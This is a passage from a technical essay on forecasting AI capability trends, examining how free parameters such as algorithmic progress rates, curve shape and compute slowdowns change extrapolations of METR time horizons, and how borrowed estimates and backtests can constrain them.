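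Suppose that training compute grows 5× a year (c = 0.70), the top of an Epoch AI estimate of 4–5×, and that the index rises 15 points a year. Then b has to be 12.8 if algorithmic progress is 3× a year (a = 0.48), and 7.9 if it is 16× (a = 1.20). Now suppose c halves, so that compute grows about 2.2× a year instead of 5×.

| Assumption about algorithmic progress | Past rise, points a year | Rise after c halves | Slowdown |
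|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year, whatever compute does | 15 | 10.5 | 30% |
| 16× a year, whatever compute does | 15 | 12.2 | 18% |
| Its growth rate halves when compute's does | 15 | 7.5 | 50% |

All three fit the past data, but five years after the slowdown begins, the index has risen by 61 points under the most optimistic assumption and 37.5 under the most pessimistic.

While compute keeps growing at the same rate, waiting for more data doesn't help separate the effect of compute from the effect of release date. The logarithm of compute rises linearly with release date, so a regression can fit the same gains using either one. Only models off the trend can separate the two effects, such as a small model released late or an unusually large one released early.

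Ho and colleagues tried such a regression as a cross-check, with one coefficient for log compute and another for release date. It gave algorithmic progress of about 20× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7× to 40×. They warned that better algorithms and bigger training runs have probably arrived together, which makes it hard to tell which contributed more. If compute grows 5× a year, their interval implies a slowdown of 15% to 23% when c halves. The 50% in the table falls outside that range only because the regression assumes that algorithms improve at a rate that doesn't depend on compute.

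There is some reason to doubt that assumption. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents extrapolated evidence that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. They are the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore come from a few old ones that saved more compute as training runs grew. That part of progress would slow if compute growth slowed, even if researchers stayed as inventive.

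### A model in which algorithms need compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach the 50% figure by a different route. In their model, companies need computing power to discover better algorithms as well as to train models. The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress, and E is the compute spent on experiments. The function F turns effective compute into a horizon. In the second equation, λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A grows.

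Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute grows exponentially, this ratio settles down. Whenever A lags behind, the ratio rises and algorithmic progress speeds up; whenever A runs ahead, the ratio falls and progress slows. It stops changing when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this takes only months at recent rates of compute growth. They also assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. If F is a power law with exponent γ, then

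growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Everything on the right is constant except the growth of compute, so halving that growth also halves the growth of the horizon.

The result depends on leaving researchers out of the second equation. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep improving AI through better algorithms without more hardware. In an appendix, they add human labour using estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This answers the objection about human researchers fairly well, but not the one about AI researchers, because AI labour could grow much faster than 1.6× a year.

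The historical evidence is that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew at steady rates between 2018 and 2025. A forecast with algorithmic progress fixed at 3× a year also predicts two steady trends, so we can't use this history to choose between 30% and 50%.

They then tested how horizons change with compute when algorithms are held fixed. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families each contain models of several sizes trained in much the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and they also inferred horizons from scores on other benchmarks. After each combination of family and benchmark was given its own intercept, a single slope relating log horizon to log compute explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because the largest Llama model had too little training data for its size. Adjusting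 for this raised the figure to 95%.

The test supports a power law for F across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive, since it uses two families and shows some flattening. It also can't show that algorithmic progress depends on compute, because everything within a family uses the same algorithms. They note in a footnote that the result fits any model with a constant exponent.

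However, the test does supply b from outside the trend. It estimates γ at 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8. Subtracting compute's contribution from the historical growth in horizons leaves algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. If algorithms improved at that rate regardless of compute, halving c from 5× growth would slow progress by 28%, or by 15% to 35% across the interval. The forecaster still has to decide whether algorithmic progress depends on compute.

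Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth after 2030 continues at its 2029–2030 rate. In their forecast, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the same milestone arrives 7 years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

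A robustness check in their appendix shows how a free term can compensate for a change in the model's shape. They let γ decline as compute grows, which fitted the Llama and Qwen results slightly better, and then re-estimated λ/β so that the model still matched past horizons. Both versions fit those horizons, but the predicted delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from 2 years to 7 when γ declines.

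### Four shapes for one history

Curvature raises the same difficulty without any mention of compute. Consider a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and ends at a ceiling:

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets the speed, and δ₂ shifts the curve in time. Far below the ceiling, σ(x) is almost equal to e^x, so the formula is approximately γ × e^δ₂ × e^(δ₁ × date). Doubling the ceiling and moving the curve later by the right amount leaves this expression unchanged, so early data can determine the speed but not the ceiling.

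At 1% of its ceiling, a sigmoid is 1% below the exponential it started out as. At 10%, it is 10% below, and at 50%, its inflection point, it is 50% below. METR (2026) put the usual error in a horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. A single model's score is therefore unlikely to reveal a ceiling before the curve is halfway to it. A long series of scores can reveal one earlier, but only if the errors are largely independent.

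*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 blog post, compares four possible curves for AI ability over time. It fits all of METR's task results at once with a model like the one behind the ECI, but relates each AI system's ability to the difficulty of single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. In this model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, though tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

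To compare the fits, the author left out one observation at a time and added up the log probabilities that each curve gave to the omitted results. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, and the author judged the four curves equally good. The table gives the mean dates at which each curve reaches two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals. The post associates the longer horizon, 125 years, with automated coding in the AI Futures Project's later model.

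| Ability over time | Parameters | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

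The three rising curves reach a horizon of one month up to 10 months apart, and a horizon of 125 years up to two and a half years apart. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were correct, so none of them includes the uncertainty about shape. The intervals are also too narrow because, as the author points out, the model treats the human times as exactly known.

The author also tried a fifth curve, which reaches infinity on a particular date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each parameter and uses the data to narrow it. Here, the data hardly changed the range for the infinity date. For a reader with access to the code, this is perhaps the clearest sign that a free term is not identifiable, because the result is still mostly the starting assumption.

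One of METR's researchers replied that the comparison used only recent models, and guessed that with data back to 2019 the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. The author refitted the curves to all the available data. The scores then differed by only about 3 points, which didn't settle the question of curvature. None of the smooth curves fit well around a visible kink in the data shortly before the recent models, which raised a further question about the date of a break in the trend.

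In its note, METR describes the same weakness in the AI Futures Project's later model. Changing the parameter that corresponds to the 10% in AI 2027 can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and METR says there is little data on that parameter.

Errors in the task lengths can also look like curvature. The times for most of METR's longer tasks are estimated, not measured. Tom Cunningham, a colleague credited in METR's note, observed that a consistent error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. It isn't obvious in which direction task-length errors would distort the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, uses only people's successful attempts to measure task length, which probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower.

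Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems determine how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4 (4 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 (about 39 minutes) lie on either side of most of that flat stretch. A forecaster could easily attribute the quick rise between them to faster progress in AI, when some of it may come from how little difficulty increases over that stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the overall exponential growth in horizons, which doesn't depend on their model.

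### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted the three-parameter sigmoid above, which levels off at a ceiling, to the 15 models that METR had counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had reported that a sigmoid fitted to its data would reach its inflection point only far in the future. Ge and colleagues got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which was already in the past.

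They also offered a reason why growth could look exponential and still be about to stop. Their second model splits the horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base part represents what a language model can do without extended reasoning. The reasoning part applies only to models trained to work through a problem step by step, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and the two are multiplied. The total keeps rising fast as the base part levels off because the reasoning part is still climbing steeply.

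Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this for a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point. Its growth rate then falls in steps as each component levels off, and once the last one has levelled off, growth stops unless a new technology arrives. In their fit of the two-part model, the base component reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning component was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The fitted model stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

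To compare the curves they used the mean squared error, in minutes squared, on the same 15 models:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible splines | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

The bottom row shows that something is wrong with this comparison. Setting γ₂ close to zero turns the two-part exponential model into METR's exponential, so its lowest possible error is at most 340. The table gives 2,875 because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the individual task results, not to the horizons. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Only the single sigmoid was fitted to minimise the error in the table. Ge and colleagues stated that this made the comparison unfair. They also stated that all the errors were in-sample and that their models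 had more parameters than METR's.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces a chart on which the next model released after the analysis already falls off the curve. In a note of 22 January, more than two weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. That estimate was evidence against a flattening curve, but it was weak because it covered one model and its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

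Later results gave stronger evidence against the sigmoid. METR's plot ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, whose time horizon METR estimated at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, but the argument against the sigmoid doesn't depend on the exact figure. A sigmoid cannot exceed twice its height at the inflection point, which this one reached in June 2025. To allow for 16 hours, it would have had to be at 8 hours or more by then, but METR's best estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out more than five months later, was under 5 hours.

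The two-part model's forecast was also too low, as was the exponential it was tracking. METR's note describes a long-run trend that doubles every 6 to 7 months and reaches 167 hours in 2030, which implies at most about two hours in May 2026. METR's data didn't test the plateau, because the plot ended before July 2026, when the two-part model was due to flatten.

Ge and colleagues claimed less than many readers assumed. Their stated goal was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The fragility claim holds up, since the four-curve comparison independently reached a similar conclusion and the long-run exponential also missed. But their abstract also claimed that the data "does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons", and the fit was poor support for this because the next few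 models overturned it. *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, kept the modest goal in its abstract, but its subtitle became *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. If the data are too weak to establish exponential growth, they are also too weak to support that subtitle.

The essay suggests that forecasters who can't tell when a trend will bend should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted since its last change. Counting from 2019 gives another seven years, with a 22% chance of a change within two. But the date of the last change is still a free term. Someone who thinks the trend last changed in 2024, when METR's horizons began to grow faster, should expect about two more years, with a 50% chance of a change within that time.

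### What AIC and BIC can add

Statisticians usually multiply Akaike's score, which Hitchcock and Sober used to weigh fit against freedom, by −2 and call it the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The best-known alternative is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve, k is the number of fitted parameters, and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. Each extra parameter adds 2 points under AIC and ln n points under BIC, which is 2.7 for 15 models. Both criteria help detect when a curve has obviously too many parameters. The spline version of the two-part model has 12 spline coefficients for 15 models, and these alone add 24 points under AIC and 32 under BIC.

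AIC and BIC would not have prevented the sigmoid's failure. If a curve's errors are normally distributed with the same variance in minutes for every model, −2 ln L equals n times the logarithm of the mean squared error, plus a constant. On the published figures, −2 ln L is lower for the single sigmoid than for METR's exponential by 15 × ln(340 ÷ 27), or about 38 points. The penalty for the sigmoid's one extra parameter is 2 points under AIC and 2.7 under BIC, so both criteria favor the sigmoid by a wide margin.

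An exponential refitted to minutes would narrow that margin, but neither criterion penalizes the choice to measure errors in minutes, and that choice of scale can matter far more than the penalty for a parameter. In minutes, a 10% miss on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the squared error, while a curve that put GPT-4's 4 minutes at zero would add only 16. The latest few models therefore dominate the fit. On a logarithmic scale, the early models count as much as the recent ones, and METR's straight line looks much better.

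Both formulas, in their usual form, also assume that the observations are independent, but record-setting models are related. Of the 15, three are versions of GPT-4, two are versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two are versions of o1, and all 15 were scored on the same tasks. If METR has misjudged the length of its hardest tasks, the horizons of all the recent models shift together, and the formulas will treat that one error as several separate observations in favor of a curve that bends to follow them. Selecting only record-setters adds a further bias, since a model with a lucky score is more likely to count as a record.

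Counting task results instead of models doesn't solve this. Pairing 228 tasks with 26 systems gives 5,928 results, which raises BIC's penalty per parameter from 2.7 points to 8.7. But the tasks belong to only 79 families, and a system that solves one task in a family will often solve others in it. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" and build the correlations into their own model. Ignoring these correlations makes the evidence for or against a bend look much stronger than it is.

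Even with the right n, these criteria estimate how well a curve would predict new data similar to the data it was fitted to, such as the score of another model released in the same years. They may not indicate how well it would predict the score of a model released three years later, because a ceiling that barely affected the earlier scores could determine the later one.

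## Finding evidence for the residual outside the forecast

When past data cannot determine the value of a free term, the forecaster has to get it from another source. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than 2× to 60× a year, so a forecaster can pick whichever one makes the curve fit. A term set this way is still a free parameter, even if its value has a citation, because the forecaster chose that value to fit the data.

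### Four tests for a borrowed value

A borrowed value is independently justified if it passes four tests.

- The researchers estimated it on data other than the series being forecast. The estimate of 3.5× a year derived from METR's time horizons fails this test in a forecast of time horizons, because it is that forecast's own residual.
- Their method could have given a different answer. If a method returns rapid progress whatever happened, its result is no evidence of rapid progress.
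- They gave an error range, and the forecaster uses all of it. In its list of estimates, Epoch AI includes a figure of 3× a year for post-training from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called it informal and gave no reasoning, so it fails.
- It measures the quantity that the forecast needs, over a comparable period.

The last test is easy to overlook because researchers call several different quantities "algorithmic progress" and express them all as a factor per year.

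### The regression behind "3× a year"

The best-known figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They studied pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and measured performance by the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. Their equation was

L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

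L is the loss, N the number of model parameters, D the amount of training data and t time in years. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The two exponentials represent algorithmic progress, since they shrink the loss each year even if N and D stay the same.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, which most people round to 3×. A later calculation on updated data widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64× a year.

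This estimate passes the first three tests for a forecast of time horizons or of the ECI. It comes from other data, its yearly terms could have turned out to be zero, and it has an error range. It does poorly on the fourth because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, while much of the recent progress has come from later stages of training, such as those that teach a model to reason step by step. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models alone gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times the compute. The 3× figure is therefore best used to describe pre-training progress up to 2023.

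### Laboratories choose their compute

The equation also assumes that all models released at the same time have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this can't be literally true, since some companies have better algorithms than others. He adds a term, ε, for how far a laboratory's algorithms are above or below the average for their date. To keep the algebra short, he considers only the data term and ignores E, which gives

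ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year ÷ β. Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves out the last term. This can bias the estimated rate if ε is related to D. The two may be related because a laboratory can see how good its algorithms are from small experiments, then decide how much data and compute to use in the full training run.

Suppose two laboratories release models on the same day. One laboratory's algorithms are ten times as data-efficient, so it uses a tenth of the data and its model reaches the same loss as the other's. A regression that doesn't account for the difference in algorithms will attribute no benefit to the extra data, and its estimate of β will be too low. But losses fell over the years as datasets grew. Because the regression attributes too little of that fall to data, it attributes too much to time, and its estimate of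 β_year is too high. Both errors raise the estimated rate of progress.

The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the most data also have the best algorithms, the regression attributes the algorithms' effect to the data and understates progress. Whitfill proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, the regression understates progress when ln D and ε are positively correlated and overstates it when they are negatively correlated. He then ran a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, setting the true rate at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. These figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ, and he advises against taking them too seriously.

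There is some evidence that the regression overstated the rate. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of around 0.37, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04 in their 2024 paper. If the experiments are right and nothing else changes, the regression overstated the rate about ninefold on a logarithmic scale, which would turn 3× a year into about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two estimates of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset. But Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the criticism was potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his paper.

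### Slopes from model families

Whitfill's preferred remedy is to run experiments in which the researcher sets the compute or the algorithms. A cheaper substitute is to compare models of different sizes within a family, as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons. Ho and colleagues did the same with their combined capability scores. Their equation was

C = k ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Within a model family, b should be constant, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. Three families of four models each, all from Meta, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168.

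For every other model, b is the part of capability that k ln F doesn't explain. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is in the denominator of the exponent, small differences in k between families have large effects on this factor.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
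|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but kept it because they had no strong reason to exclude it. They were right to, because dropping an inconvenient family after seeing its result would have introduced another free choice. With it included, the range is 1× to 50×. When they followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×, with a range of 3× to 40×.

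Whether a forecaster can use the 6× depends on what is being forecast. The 6× fails the first test in a forecast of the ECI, which uses the same method and kind of data as the 6× estimate. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If training compute grew 4.5× a year, it contributed 0.168 × ln 4.5, or about 0.25 units. The estimate attributes the remaining 0.30 to algorithms, so putting the 6× back into a forecast of the index would recover the historical trend. A forecaster has a better case for using the 6× to predict time horizons, because METR measures them on its own set of tasks.

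### Catching up with an earlier model

The numbers are much higher for a different question, how quickly other developers can match a capability after someone has reached it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, the researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope was 16× a year, and an average using subjective weights was about 60×.

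This method only partly passes the second test. Each model on the line has to use less compute than the one before, so the line always shows progress. The data still determine the slope, but each line has only a few models, so the estimates are imprecise. The slopes for single levels of capability ranged from 1.15× to about 19,000× a year. Epoch AI illustrates how such figures arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and reached similar performance with around a fifth of the training compute. Extended to a year, that is a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million.

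One critic argued that the result was mostly due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had reportedly used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, which made later models look very efficient by comparison. When the researcher removed both models, the weighted average fell from about 60× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the claim was wrong, though such a large fall from removing two models is a good reason to prefer the median. The critic also expected the compute needed to match one recent model to fall about 13× over the following year, which is close to the researcher's median.

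Other objections still apply to the median. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they run, which offsets part of the compute saved in training. MIRI's overall estimate for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Catch-up is probably faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can copy existing models. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities using 3% of the compute used for the original. This reduction in compute was only possible because the larger model already existed, so a forecast of when AI will first reach some new level should not assume a similar one.

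### Experiments on algorithms and data

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by training models with old and new methods and comparing them directly. Hans Gundlach and colleagues did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which traced most of the measured gains to two innovations. They began with ablations, changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute. The changes and the switch from older LSTM networks together gave a 7.9× gain, but multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7×. Forecasters who multiply published improvements will therefore tend to overstate their combined effect.

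The next step was to train LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from about 8× at an easy target to 29× at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023 and multiplied three contributions:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7× from a better balance between model size and training data
- 2.6× from everything else they counted, whose benefit did not depend on scale

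The total is about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, and some later work still quotes those figures. The 2024 regression implied 22,000× over the same period. Better data, other innovations or errors in the extrapolation could account for the difference. The extrapolation is long. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than 2023 compute budgets.

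These experiments also show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm one starts from. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with more compute every year, with a mixture-of-experts design that uses only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. Both rates are correct, but only the second applies to a developer who already uses transformers. The part of the total gain that didn't depend on scale, 2.6× in 11 years, is only about 9% a year.

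Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying these gives 44×, but, as in the ablations, the measured gain from changing both was much smaller, at 1.57× a year or about 15× over the six years.

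Patel and Han list several reasons why their rate is lower than 3×. Some improvements may help only at larger scales, the experiment did not cover better tokenizers (which split text into units for the model) or synthetic data, and other benchmarks would have rewarded other kinds of text. Other errors may have made their rate too high. Careful filtering probably matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste. Most of the newer collections are also better selections from the same crawl of the web, and developers can't keep improving those selections forever.

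The balance between data and algorithms may also be changing. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) sees signs that real changes in algorithms, such as new architectures and the methods that made reinforcement learning work, have begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024. A rate measured in one period could therefore be wrong for the next, even if the experiment was perfect.

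A rough calculation from costs gives a similar rate to the experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that costs $73 and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years. Cheaper hardware explains about 6× of that, leaving 100×, or 1.9× a year. Byrnes suggests splitting the 100× into 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimising for particular hardware and 8× from better data. Only the total is supported by evidence. He chose the three parts to show that his general account could fit, and many other splits would also multiply to 100.

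### Which estimate a forecast may borrow

The table also includes another kind of estimate, for the cost of running a model after training. It comes from *The Price of Progress*, another paper led by Gundlach, as reported by Tadepalli.

| Estimate | Factor per year | What became cheaper | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× (1.5× to 64×) | Pre-training to a given loss | 2012–2023 |
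| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) | Training to a given combined score | To 2025 |
| MIRI, median | 16× (no range for the median) | Matching a capability already reached | 2023–2025 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× (no range) | Pre-training to a given loss, compared with LSTMs | 2012–2023 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57× (1.49× to 1.65×, one standard deviation) | Small pre-training runs to a given benchmark score | 2019–2025 |
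| *The Price of Progress* | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×, 90% interval) | Running open models at a given score on science questions | 2024–2025 |

The 6× from model families is the closest match for a forecast of the best models over the next few years, if compute keeps growing as before and the forecast isn't of the index itself. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho guessed 10× after allowing for post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, and said the guess might change from day to day. A forecaster who uses either figure should carry its whole range through the calculation to the final date.

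The historical rates are probably too high for a forecast in which compute growth slows, because they include savings that depended on growing training runs. The experimental rates of 9% and 57% a year are closer to the savings that remain at a fixed scale, but they are probably too low because they leave out post-training. It is better to run the forecast with each value and show both dates than to average the values, because an average of two different quantities has no clear meaning.

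The catch-up rate belongs in forecasts of how soon smaller companies or other countries will match today's best models, and the running-cost rate belongs in forecasts of how many copies of a model a company can afford to run.

The training and running-cost estimates in the table are both close to 3×. Tadepalli reads this similarity as agreement, but Byrnes, who describes himself as no expert, thinks it is a coincidence. In his view, running costs fall mainly because developers distil ever-better large models into small ones, which has little to do with improvements in pre-training. If he is right, either estimate could be wrong without casting doubt on the other.

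### A forecast with four borrowed estimates

Tadepalli's own forecast shows how much can depend on this choice. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more hardware or more researchers. One of the two conditions in the model is

growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research input > 1

Efficiency here means how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. Tadepalli estimates from staff numbers at AI companies that research input grows by 0.86 a year. These rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.69 is a doubling. For efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates. The last column shows the ratio each estimate would give on its own.

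| Source of the efficiency estimate | Growth a year | Weight | Ratio if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models, 2024–2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pre-training regression, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | | 1.07 |

The ratio is above 1 in three of the estimates and a tenth of the required level in the fourth. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions held in 49% of runs, and uncertainty about efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

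Tadepalli acknowledges the mismatches. Only the running-cost estimate measures the right quantity, but it covers a small group of open models from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022. The three training estimates serve as a cross-check because they cover about a decade.

Two further problems make the result less certain than the simulation suggests. First, the 95% range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes one of the four estimates used to produce it. Tadepalli sets the width by averaging the studies' error ranges, so disagreement between the studies doesn't widen the range. Second, the running-cost estimate comes from years in which the largest models kept growing. If Byrnes is right about distillation, running costs would fall more slowly once that growth stopped, as it would under the fixed supply of compute that the forecast assumes.

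### Biological anchors

In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological-anchors forecast, a good fit to past scores could not hide a mistake in an input, because she set the inputs separately instead of choosing them to reproduce a trend in AI capabilities. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system by comparing the training with biological processes, such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. She then used projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute.

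Cotra's median date was around 2050. According to Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. She had deliberately lowered her estimate of that progress, partly because developers can tune systems to benchmarks and make progress look faster than it is. Her estimate could already be compared with a measurement described by Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell 44× by 2019, or by half about every 15 months.

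Algorithmic progress was a separate input, so critics could identify it as the likely error, replace it and see how far the date moved without changing the rest of the forecast. The size of the correction still depends on which modern estimate one trusts, since Patel and Han's 1.57× a year would imply a smaller one than the 10× that Ho favours. Critics can also check hardware prices and spending against the record, but they can't check the biological comparison, because nobody will know how much compute a transformative system needs until someone has trained one.

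## Testing the forecast on data it did not use

A backtest checks the whole forecast at once. This matters because a forecaster can borrow sound values for several free terms and still choose the wrong curve or combine the inputs badly.

### Running a backtest

1. Choose a cutoff date and set aside everything that came out after it. The candidate curves should be ones that a forecaster could have written down on that date.
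2. Refit every free term to the earlier data alone. That means break dates, ceilings, weights and corrections to the scores as well as the slope.
3. Predict at horizons fixed in advance, such as 6 and 12 months after the cutoff.
4. Score the predictions, and score a baseline forecast on the same outcomes.
5. Move the cutoff forward and repeat until the data run out.

Statisticians call this an expanding window, because the training data grow with each round.

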